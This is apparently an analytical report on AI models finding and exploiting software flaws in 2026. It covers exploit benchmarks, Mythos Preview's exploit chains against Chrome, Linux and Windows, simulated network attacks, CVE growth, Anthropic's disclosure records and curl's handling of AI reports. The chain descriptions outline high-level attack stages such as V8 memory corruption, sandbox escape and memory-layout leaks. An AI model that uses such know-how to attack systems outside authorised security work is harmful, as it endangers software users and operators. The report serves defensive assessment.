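ExploitBench tests AI models on 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome. A model gets the old version and the repair, and has to build an exploit that works with V8's own sandbox switched on. A program checks the results, so no person or model has to judge them. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so with the standard set-up, though one did so twice with a private set-up. In a browser, such an exploit would take over roughly one tab, so a complete attack would still need a way out of Chrome's main sandbox.

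ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. The model gets a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to exploit it. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15, but the testers had switched off the security protections. Even without those protections, Mythos Preview solved fewer than a fifth of the tasks, a lower share than one would expect from the 72.4%.

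Attackers could use the same skill on flaws that already have a patch. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel. From these it built eight working exploits for Firefox and eight complete exploit chains that gave an ordinary Windows user full control of the machine. The first demonstration of a Windows flaw took 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Water companies that wait 82 days for a maintenance stop, as in the Formbox example, are at greater risk from exploits built this way than from the search for unknown flaws.

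A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, shows why it is worth trying to build an exploit. Carlini and colleagues write that, from the code alone, they might have thought a standard protection made the flaw useless to attackers, but the protection did not cover that piece of code. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gives a stranger full control of the server, with no human help after the first request. Opus 4.6 had also exploited the flaw for another company, but only with human guidance.

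As of April, Mythos Preview had found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them that way, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It succeeded only in attacks that required an existing account on the machine.

### Results on attacking networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had models attack simulated networks. In April it found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks and was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, Digital Today reports. A newer version of the model completed that simulation, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts and a second one, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos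 cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

These tests come closest to a real break-in because the model has to carry out a long series of steps, each of which depends on the ones before. With ten attempts per simulation, the exact success rates are uncertain, but the model could certainly carry out such an attack. The institute says, in an account reproduced by OODA Loop, that the testers explicitly told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, and that the networks were vulnerable. It also estimates that such work would take human professionals days. An organisation that keeps its systems up to date and has people watching for intruders would be harder to attack, but the tests do not establish how much harder.

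### The demonstrations of 27 October

Five days after Clinton's October post, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what its models could do if misused, published its strongest evidence so far. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased research model had developed over the previous months. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) lists what each attack required and when the software's maker fixed it.

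| Target | What the attack achieved | What it needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Ran a program outside the browser's sandbox | The user opens a malicious page | 20 October 2026 |
| Safari | Read data from other websites, such as email or a bank account | The user opens a malicious page while signed in to those sites | 29 June 2026 |
| Android | Copied photos and other data from a locked phone | The phone itself and a USB connection | Fixed, according to Anthropic |
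| Windows | Crashed a server and kept it down | A server that answers HTTP/3 requests, a newer way of delivering web pages | April 2026 |
| Linux | Ran commands with full administrator rights | A server that accepts multipath TCP, connections that use several network routes at once | 15 October 2026 |

The Chrome attack is the best example of a chain. The first of its four flaws corrupted memory in V8. The second broke out of V8's own sandbox and took over the process that displays the page. The third revealed how the more powerful main process had arranged its memory, and the fourth allowed the attack to run a program there. The researchers chose the Mac's Calculator, but an attacker could have chosen a harmful program. Unlike the Firefox test in the spring, this attack targeted a standard browser with its protections on.

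On Linux, the model took over a machine remotely without a password or any action by its owner, which Mythos Preview had failed to do in April. The flaw arises when one processor core releases memory that another core is still using. Failed attempts do not crash the server, so an attacker can keep trying. Clubic's *L'IA d'Anthropic a percé les défenses de Linux, Chrome et Safari* reports that in Anthropic's demonstration, discovering the memory layout took 48 minutes and gaining control took five more.

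The other three attacks did not take over the whole device. The Safari attack changed a few values in the browser's memory, including one that controls whether a website is blocked from reading another's data. On Android, the model combined weaknesses in open code and Google's closed software to copy data from a Pixel 9 without unlocking it. The Windows attack only crashed a server and used a single flaw, so it was not strictly a "chain".

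Anthropic says that the work needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". Outsiders cannot check this claim, and The Hacker News points out that Anthropic does not break it down for each attack. People certainly provided the set-up, which Clubic's *Claude a réussi à pirater Chrome, Safari et Android* describes as a platform that ran many agents in parallel. Some agents inspected code while others looked for ways around a program's restrictions, and the platform included tools for analysing software whose source code is secret. This is still less help than the researchers gave in April, when Mythos Preview found the first steps of several browser attacks by itself and people then worked with it to make the attacks more serious.

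The flaws themselves are easier to verify. Kumari writes in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google assigned CVE numbers to 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic had reported, including 13 sandbox escapes. In its release notes, Google credits an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude" for some of the fixes. Apple also credits Anthropic, but the public record of the Windows flaw doesn't say who found it.

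*Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes a similar achievement by XBOW, a security firm, which in August built an attack on a test version of Chrome that chained three flaws. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that this would have taken four people six to nine months before language models. XBOW's first attempt took two months and its second took six days. Google paid $250,000 for it, which is good evidence that the attack worked. Human planning played a clear part, because XBOW's staff divided the work into parallel searches with narrower goals instead of asking one agent for a complete attack. Even if Anthropic has understated its own researchers' share of the work, an expert team now needs far less time.

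None of the five demonstrations involved a defended organisation. The Linux attack came closest, because a stranger could have used it to enter a real server, but the test ended once the model controlled that one machine. Kumari cautions that the research does not mean AI can automatically break into every browser or operating system.

Anthropic concluded that one model can now do work that until recently only a few specialist teams could manage. It recommends that developers have models check every proposed change to a program to catch flaws before they reach users. This is the beginning of what Clinton calls vulnzero, but it helps only with unreleased code. Anthropic has also given a larger group of selected security professionals access to its strongest models.

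## How fast is the number of known flaws growing?

The public CVE register gained entries more than twice as fast in 2026 as in 2025. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by the afternoon of 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). CVE.ICU, a website that tracks the register, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The average was about 316 entries a day in 2026 on VulnCheck's count, up from 132 a day in 2025 on CVE.ICU's.

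The later of the two November counts is about 2,500 lower. Such disagreements are common. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who deal with break-ins, counted 49,972 entries for 2025. The gaps are small compared with the growth, but a trend should come from a single source. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes monthly totals in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), last updated on 5 December.

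| Month | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 as a multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1.0 |
| February | 3,671 | 4,417 | 1.2 |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | 1.5 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | 1.4 |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 1.7 |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | 2.1 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 2.6 |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 3.5 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,922 | 3.5 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | 4.0 |
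| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 5.7 |

The year began much like the one before, and most of the growth came after the spring. The 5.7 for November slightly overstates the growth, because November 2025 had unusually few entries. November 2026 had 4.3 times as many entries as an average month of 2025. That is well below the tenfold rise in findings that Anthropic told security teams in April to plan for, though a company that scans its own code also finds flaws that never get a CVE number.

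The growth has also slowed. The monthly total rose by about 25% in both July and August, 22% in September, 14% in October and only 1% in November. Epoch AI's count of 3,291 entries for the first days of December overstates the pace, because nearly all of those days were working days. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that only 8% of entries in the spring appeared at weekends. Adjusted for that weekly pattern, December began at roughly 600 entries a day, close to November's 574.

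### More than two years combined, but not double

Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to 39,718 entries for 2024 and 47,801 for 2025, or 87,519 for both years. The total for 2026 passed that at the end of October and stood at 109,348 on 5 December, which is 25% more. The widely repeated claim that 2026 has already had double the entries of 2024 and 2025 combined is therefore wrong. *AI Found 100,000 Software Flaws This Year* (Faisal, 2026) takes the claim from a WIRED newsletter. The mistake may have arisen because the 2026 total is more than double that of 2025 alone. Faisal's headline is also wrong, because the 100,000 includes every flaw in the register, regardless of who found it or how.

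### What forecasters expected

In February, FIRST predicted about 59,427 entries for 2026, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). FIRST also said a total of 70,000 to 100,000 was entirely possible. If entries keep arriving at November's rate, the 2026 total will pass the top of the interval around 20 December.

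Jerry Gamblin, who works on FIRST's forecasts, reported in May that entries were already 46% above the February forecast. But he put that forecast at 43,757, which is lower than the total for 2025. Press reports put it at 59,427, which would mean about 19,500 entries by the end of April if they were spread evenly over the year. The actual number was 20,293, only 4% more.

Gamblin raised the forecast to 65,632, and the register passed that number in September. The new model predicted 5,784 entries for October, but nearly three times as many were added. Gamblin had warned that the model assumed organisations would keep publishing entries as they had in the spring.

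### What an entry in the register stands for

More than 400 organisations issue CVE numbers, mostly for flaws in their own products, and they differ in which flaws they register. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer who posts as gregkh (2026), says that companies such as Apple and Microsoft register only the flaws they consider severe. Open-source projects cannot know how other people use their code, so they have to register everything. *Разработчики Linux опубликовали 432 CVE за два дня* (2026), in the Russian magazine Хакер, explains that for the Linux kernel this includes almost any bug that can affect a running system. In July the kernel team published 432 CVE numbers in two days, far more than a system administrator could assess by hand.

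Some entries do not represent a separate flaw. Jericho (2026) compared the register with VulnDB, a private database that covers every CVE entry and many flaws without a number. VulnDB recorded 44,146 vulnerabilities in 2025, while the register published 48,175, so at least 4,000 entries, or about 8%, were not distinct vulnerabilities. But VulnDB also lists more than 116,000 flaws that have never had a CVE number. Flaws in the small programs that AI assistants write on demand and people soon throw away also rarely reach any register (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

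Severity scores suggest that the surge does not consist mainly of trivial entries. In October 2026, half of all new entries were rated high or critical (a CVSS score of 7 or more), compared with 41% a year earlier. But the organisation that issues an entry's number often sets its score too, and a severe flaw may never be attacked. By VulnCheck's count, attackers are known to have used only about 1.4% of this year's entries.

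Epoch AI counts entries by the month they were published, which can be long after the flaw was discovered, as it was with PHP2Shell. Under the 90-day deadline that Anthropic and others have used, a gap of up to three months is normal, so the October and November entries partly reflect searches made in the summer.

The register was also growing long before AI models were any good at finding flaws. It received 14,287 entries in 2020 and more than three times as many in 2025. Part of that increase came from changes in how flaws are recorded. Linux began issuing its own numbers in February 2024, and around the same time several security firms started numbering flaws in WordPress add-ons on a large scale. At the average growth rate of those five years, the register would have received about 61,000 entries in 2026. It has already received nearly 50,000 more than that, with several weeks of the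 year left.

None of this shows how many flaws exist. A CVE count measures reporting activity, not how insecure software is (Poleg, 2026, *Software vulnerabilities published per month*). The count can therefore rise while software gets safer. The register grew by two when the PHP2Shell flaws became public, but after the repair PHP was safer than it had been for 14 years.

A count that stops rising is just as ambiguous, because flaws might be running out or the people who check reports and write the entries might be unable to work any faster. Help Net Security observes that a dip in the numbers often means staff are ill or on holiday. Participants at a July meeting on AI held by the organisation behind the register reported sharply higher workloads, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). November's near-standstill is therefore weak evidence that discovery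 has levelled off.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

AI accounts for rather little of the growth in the first four months of 2026. Entries credited to AI made up less than 1% of the total. Gamblin's breakdown by issuing organisation shows that GitHub, which publishes warnings about flaws in open-source programs, issued 4,313 entries, up from 785 in the same months of 2025. VulnCheck issued 837, up from 26. Their combined increase of 4,339 was about as large as the whole register's net growth. Much of GitHub's increase came from giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed under its own system.

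GitHub's Madison Oliver Ficorilli instead emphasised a "systemic shift" in how people report vulnerabilities, with no single reporter behind more than about 3% of the volume (Garrity, 2026, *The First CVE Wave*). That rules out one enthusiast with a powerful tool, but not hundreds of people with AI models or a clerical effort to number old flaws, and both were probably going on. In June, Help Net Security attributed the excess over the forecast mostly to AI. For January to April, Gamblin's breakdown is better evidence because it is based on a count.

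But old flaws with new numbers cannot account for most of the entries added in the summer and autumn. Gamblin projected that GitHub and VulnCheck together would issue 10,800 entries from May to December. The register received 85,793 from May to November alone. Even if all the projected entries were old flaws, they would make up only about an eighth of that total.

Epoch AI also looked at 21 large suppliers and open-source projects. In June these organisations reported about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026). The count includes GitHub only for flaws in its own products, so the increase can't have come from GitHub's catalogue of flaws in other people's software.

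The timing of the increase fits fairly well with AI as the cause. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and a version for security work two weeks later. April had fewer entries than March, and the climb began in May. Researchers would cause a delay of weeks or months if they first reported flaws privately and waited for repairs. Timing alone proves little, but no other proposed explanation comes close to accounting for the size of the increase.

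By November, Josh Bressers, who coordinates vulnerability disclosure at VulnCheck, was saying that AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing". Bressers sees many reports and is well placed to estimate this, but the statement is a judgement rather than a count. Clubic (2026) turned it into the stronger claim that researchers had found most of this year's flaws with AI's help.

It is much safer to say that AI caused most of the increase than that it found most of the flaws. From January to November 2026 the register received 106,057 entries, 63,688 more than in the same months of 2025. If AI were responsible for all of the additional entries and none of the others, its share of the total would be 60%. To reach half of the total, it would have to account for about five sixths of the increase. The true share could be higher, because many researchers who used to search by hand surely now use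 models for the same work.

Far fewer flaws can be traced directly to AI. Garrity (2026) counted 1,061 in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* by combining VulnCheck's own list with one from a research initiative at Berkeley. That is equal to about 3% of the register's entries for the first half of the year. By 9 November, Anthropic's researchers and models were credited with 442 entries, or 0.5% of the year's total.

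These figures are best read as a minimum, since finders often don't say which tools they used. For example, Chrome's entries were up 563% by May, and Google was taking part in Project Glasswing, but Garrity found no confirmation of which tools caused the increase and could only suspect AI.

Some suppliers are more open about their use of AI. Mozilla has described in detail how it used Anthropic's models on Firefox, and Microsoft credits AI for its record batches of fixes, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports. Palo Alto Networks, whose entries had risen by 37% by May, said it was searching its products with models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's threat analysts wrote in September that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and the types of flaws found, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

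Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sell AI models, so they have a commercial interest in this account. The Linux maintainers, who have no such interest, say much the same. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that AI-written reports had made the kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable. Kroah-Hartman said the reports had become much better in recent months and expected their number to keep growing.

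Even with full disclosure, it would be hard to divide the credit between AI and people. Naveen Sunkavally found a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs, and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". Most people would call that an AI discovery. Calif's work on PHP is harder to classify because experts directed it.

AI can also raise the count by adding new software that has flaws of its own. In a tally that Kroah-Hartman posted during 2026, OpenClaw, a recent open-source AI agent, had 497 entries, nearly twice as many as Firefox. Kroah-Hartman praised the project for documenting its flaws so thoroughly. Those entries are part of the growth AI has caused, but they don't support the warning that AI is uncovering mistakes in the older software that everyone already depends on.

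## How well does Anthropic's own record support the warning?

By the time Clinton wrote the October post, Anthropic had almost a year of its own results from searching other people's software for flaws. It keeps two tallies. The first counts flaws that partners in Project Glasswing found, mainly in their own systems. It is very large, and outsiders can't check it. The second counts flaws in open-source programs that Anthropic scanned itself, and outsiders can check part of it.

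### What the partners found

The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*.

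Anthropic announced in October that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The whole CVE register gained about 30,000 entries in those four months, so at least three quarters of these flaws did not appear there at the time. There may be an innocent explanation, since flaws in a company's own code often never get a CVE number and others may have been waiting for a patch, but it means outsiders cannot look most of them up.

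The number comes from a survey of only some of the partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which would mean more than 600,000 flaws. This extrapolation is risky because the partners with the most to report may also have been the most willing to respond.

A few partners have given details. Techzine reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, rated 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla's 271 flaws are better evidence, because the repairs are in a version of Firefox that anyone can download. Together these two cases make up less than 2% of the 129,000. The total also counts flaws found rather than flaws repaired, so it supports what Clinton said about discovery but doesn't show how many flaws were repaired.

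### The open-source scans, stage by stage

For open-source software, Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that follows the findings from first suspicion to repair. These are the counts for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reported a candidate (a crash or a suspected flaw) | 37,966 | |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| The firm judged it valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
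| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |
| Anthropic marked it "fixed" in its ledger | 217 | 4.3% of those reported |

Outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the 5,087 reported findings. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to the maintainers and warns that some may be false.

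The firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, and Anthropic reported 1,862 of them to maintainers after review. Some of the more than 4,000 others are duplicates or flaws that someone else had already reported. But Anthropic says that many are real bugs that it has not yet had the capacity to report. Part of the delay in fixing these bugs therefore occurs before maintainers hear about them.

The ledger is a separate public list with 7,349 entries. Until a flaw becomes public, its entry shows little more than a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the description of the flaw. Changing even one letter of the description would change the hash, so when Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company has not rewritten it in the meantime. The hash can't prove that the flaw was real, and the dates beside it come from Anthropic's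 own records.

Anthropic counts 629 flaws as "patched upstream" and 217 as "fixed". Its *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "patched upstream" to mean that a patch has appeared since Anthropic sent its report, but doesn't define "fixed". Anthropic probably marks an entry as fixed only once it publishes the details, which until now it has usually done 45 days after the patch. If so, 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired, and 217 is the number of repairs that outsiders can examine. Even 629 may be too low. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Anthropic explained that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so it has to find those patches itself.

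Maintainers have patched flaws at a steady pace. By 22 May, they had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The number of patches reached 421 in late August and 629 in early November, or roughly three a day in both periods. But reports arrived faster, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 in May to about 4,460 in November. This is the best support in Anthropic's own data for the claim that repair is not keeping pace.

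### What the 94.2% measures

The firms didn't review a random sample, so the 94.2% can't reliably be applied to all 37,966 candidates, which would give nearly 36,000 real vulnerabilities. Anthropic prioritises findings that look critical or high in severity, and nobody knows how many of the other 83% are real. A model may well be more reliable about a severe memory error than about a minor flaw.

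The rate also counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. This fairly measures how often Claude is right about the code, but it overstates how many new and useful discoveries the model has made. Anthropic describes the number of valid findings as only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable.

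The rate has risen since the summer, but new reviews alone can't explain the rise. By 26 August the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576, or 91.4%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By 2 November the number of reviewed findings had grown by 1,368, but the number of confirmed ones had grown by 1,433. Somebody must have changed at least 65 earlier verdicts to valid or removed rejected findings from the count. There may be good reasons for either, since a firm can reject a real bug by mistake, but the increase is not evidence that Claude has become more accurate.

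### VulnCheck's audit and the replies

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has followed the programme since April and become its most persistent critic. His November verdict, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), was harsh. The 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic average only about 63 a month, and attackers have used two of the flaws. Over two months, duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,650 and withdrawn findings rose from 245 to 419, while Anthropic marked only 15 more flaws as fixed.

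Garrity concluded that the fixes had stalled, but the figure of 15 comes from the ledger. On the dashboard, patches rose by 208 over the same period. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the audit with Anthropic's data, makes a similar point about the two repair figures. It also correctly objects that the ledger leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products. Garrity's figures therefore can't measure all of Glasswing, but readers have to take those other repairs largely on trust.

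Garrity also took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held them back. Anthropic's glossary rules this out for most of them, because a duplicate in the ledger is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. There is some other evidence for Garrity's worry. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that 18 flaws already had a patch by the time Anthropic reported them.

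VulnCheck understated the problem of duplicates. It put them at 4.4% of all findings, but Anthropic marks duplicates only in the ledger, where they make up 22.5% of the entries. So the 37,966 candidates probably include thousands of duplicates too.

The two flaws known to have been exploited so far are in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and in Rejetto HTTP File Server. Two out of 442 is about 0.5%, a third of the rate that VulnCheck found for this year's whole register. Garrity sees the low rate as a reason to doubt that the discoveries are dangerous. It could also mean that the programme works, since its purpose is to get flaws repaired before attackers learn of them.

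Some press reports misstated the numbers. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) wrote that Anthropic had reported "almost 13%" of the 5,276 ledger entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. Anthropic had reported 4,866, which is 92% of those entries and 13% of all the candidates. The magazine also described all 5,276 as validated, although no outside firm had checked most of the reported ones. It said the 217 fixes were less than 0.5% of the candidates, but they were 0.6%.

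### How severe are the flaws?

Anthropic launched Glasswing with claims of thousands of severe vulnerabilities, and Claude often supplied the severity ratings behind such claims. In September, Garrity looked at the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

Some of this gap is expected. Anthropic reports the findings that look worst first, so the sample contains few that Claude considered minor, and a closer look will mostly lower the ratings. The maintainers' figure is still close to the share of high and critical entries in the whole register in October, so the flaws Claude finds seem to be about as severe as other registered flaws.

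KIberblick reports that Anthropic has acknowledged maintainers' complaints about exaggerated severity ratings. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree. Exaggeration matters most for the partners' tally, in which Anthropic counts more than 33,000 of the verified flaws as critical or high. If a model supplied those ratings, human reviewers would probably lower many of them.

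### Reports that no person has checked

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends model-written reports to open-source projects before any person has reviewed them. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that only projects that opt in receive the reports. Anthropic said it made the change because its models had produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them.

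The service removes the queue at Anthropic's end by having maintainers do the checking. This can be worth the extra work for a project with several experienced developers, because they know their code better than an outside firm does and they hear about flaws months sooner. But a single volunteer, like the maintainer of the invented Formbox, might spend every evening checking reports.

At the launch, Anthropic said it had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. On 2 November it counted only 3,225 direct reports. It had since discovered that many of its findings were duplicates, and it had withdrawn others. Anthropic apparently didn't need to send about a third of those reports.

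Direct reports also fit poorly with Anthropic's disclosure policy. Anthropic says there that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding before it goes out, and that it will not send more than maintainers can absorb. Many maintainers had agreed to receive reports without the outside firms' check, but these made up 63% of the reports sent by November, so they are no longer much of an exception.

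KIberblick runs its own small AI search and checks every finding before reporting it. Of its 120 findings in 15 projects, maintainers have fixed 80%, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. KIberblick has its own service to promote, and a project can deal with eight reports far more easily than 45. Still, the comparison suggests that careful checking beforehand gets more flaws fixed per report.

### What happened at curl

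The best-documented case of a project receiving reports of vulnerabilities found with AI is curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. The project roughly estimates that curl has 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes publicly about nearly every step.

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports. It also moved reporting to GitHub, but Stenberg soon considered this a mistake, and on 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, a platform for such reports, without restoring the rewards (Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*). Until then, the project had received many invented reports from people using AI. Those almost disappeared in the spring, and a large number of mostly accurate reports replaced them.

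In May, Stenberg received an analysis of curl by Mythos Preview with five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities. After hours of work, the curl team found that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing", as SecurityWeek reported, and saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had.

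The result is weaker evidence about other software, because curl is one of the most thoroughly tested programs of its kind. The model's own analysis included this point, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*. The same kind of search may find many more flaws in a program that nobody has audited.

The rest of the year showed that curl had many more flaws to find. The maintainers were so exhausted that they refused all vulnerability reports in July. On 14 October they released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities. One of these was rated high severity, which had happened only twice since 2021, and they brought the release forward because of it (Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, roughly a third of all those in its history. Stenberg wrote that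 all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. His doubts about one model in May therefore did not extend to AI in general.

On 26 October curl changed its rules again. Anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity must now report it in public, where other people can help assess and fix it. Only high and critical flaws stay private. Attackers can read the public reports too, and Stenberg admits this gives them slightly more time to exploit the less severe flaws. The team accepted that risk because it could no longer handle all the reports alone.

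Around the same time, a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner. The first email arrived on 5 November and contained 45 supposed vulnerabilities, along with 23 ordinary bugs. VulnCheck's audit, published four days later, reported that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports made public so far, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet assessed nine. Several news sites repeated those numbers, but they were provisional. The team's verdict on all 45 is in Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

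| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The report had the problem backwards. If the team had followed its advice, they would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

These results help explain how a maintainer could be disappointed despite the 94.2% success rate. In 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, Claude had found a real bug. Anthropic's outside firms might have counted many of those as valid. But a bug is a vulnerability only if someone could use it to do harm, and just five of the reports, or 11%, met that standard. The share might have been higher elsewhere, because this code was already well tested and the team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

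Claude had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so exaggerated severity was not the main problem this time. Stenberg called the reports high in quality but said they were far too long and described bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but most repairs still took human effort, and eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. If the findings stay this trivial, curl may leave the service.

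### Who gains from the alarm?

Some of Anthropic's critics suspect a sales pitch. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic public relations move and disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He also found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details. Outsiders can now use the ledger to read the details of the flaws that Anthropic has revealed, which resolves part of that objection, but it still applies to the 129,000.

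Anthropic has a commercial interest in the warning. It sells Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches, and the product page promotes it by citing Anthropic's own vulnerability research. Glasswing participants pay for Mythos Preview once their free credits run out. Impressive numbers about its models were also very useful to Anthropic in November, when it was courting investors. EconoTimes reports that on 10 November the company began presenting its initial public offering, a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each that would raise around $60 billion.

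Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked in IT Brew whether AI companies should set the terms of such partnerships and choose who may join. Governments have traditionally had a large part in those decisions.

Anthropic's interest in selling AI does not make its findings false. It publishes unflattering figures, including the 12% patch rate, and in November it lowered three of its totals after discovering the duplicates. The maintainers who released 629 patches did so because they thought the code needed changing. The commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the figures that only Anthropic and its partners can see, such as the fivefold extrapolation, than to doubt the ones that maintainers have tested.

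VulnCheck has a commercial interest too. It sells data about vulnerabilities, including which ones attackers use, and KIberblick points out that the November audit ended with an advertisement for VulnCheck's products. It suits that business to tell customers that most AI discoveries don't matter and that they should concentrate on the few exploited flaws. Garrity's counts mostly hold up, but the conclusions are stronger than the counts justify.

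Stenberg is harder to suspect of exaggerating for profit. He has mocked the marketing around Mythos, yet he says the curl team is close to its limit and expects no let-up in the reports for several months. He does sell support for curl, but no new customers signed up during the July break, when only paying customers could get help with security problems.

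## Why do repairs lag behind discoveries?

Anyone who wants to find more flaws can run more copies of a model, day and night. Repairs need people who know the program, tests that resemble real use, and owners who install the fix. After a flaw is reported, it must be triaged, and a fix must be written, tested, released and installed before users are safe from it. AI has sped up some of these steps far more than others.

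### How a backlog grows

A hypothetical software team receives 100 vulnerability reports a month and can handle 60, so its backlog grows by 40 a month. After a year, 480 reports are waiting, and a new one at the end of the queue will wait eight months.

| Case | Reports per month | Handled per month | Growth of backlog per month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 40 | 480 |
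| Reports double | 200 | 60 | 140 | 1,680 |
| Capacity doubles | 100 | up to 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Both double | 200 | 120 | 80 | 960 |
| Team fixes only the most dangerous fifth | 100 | 20 | 80, none of them dangerous | 960 |

When reports double, the backlog grows three and a half times as fast, because every extra report joins the queue. If reports stay at their original rate, doubling the team's capacity stops the growth but leaves room for only 20 old reports a month. A team that did this after a year of falling behind would need two more years to clear its backlog of 480 reports.

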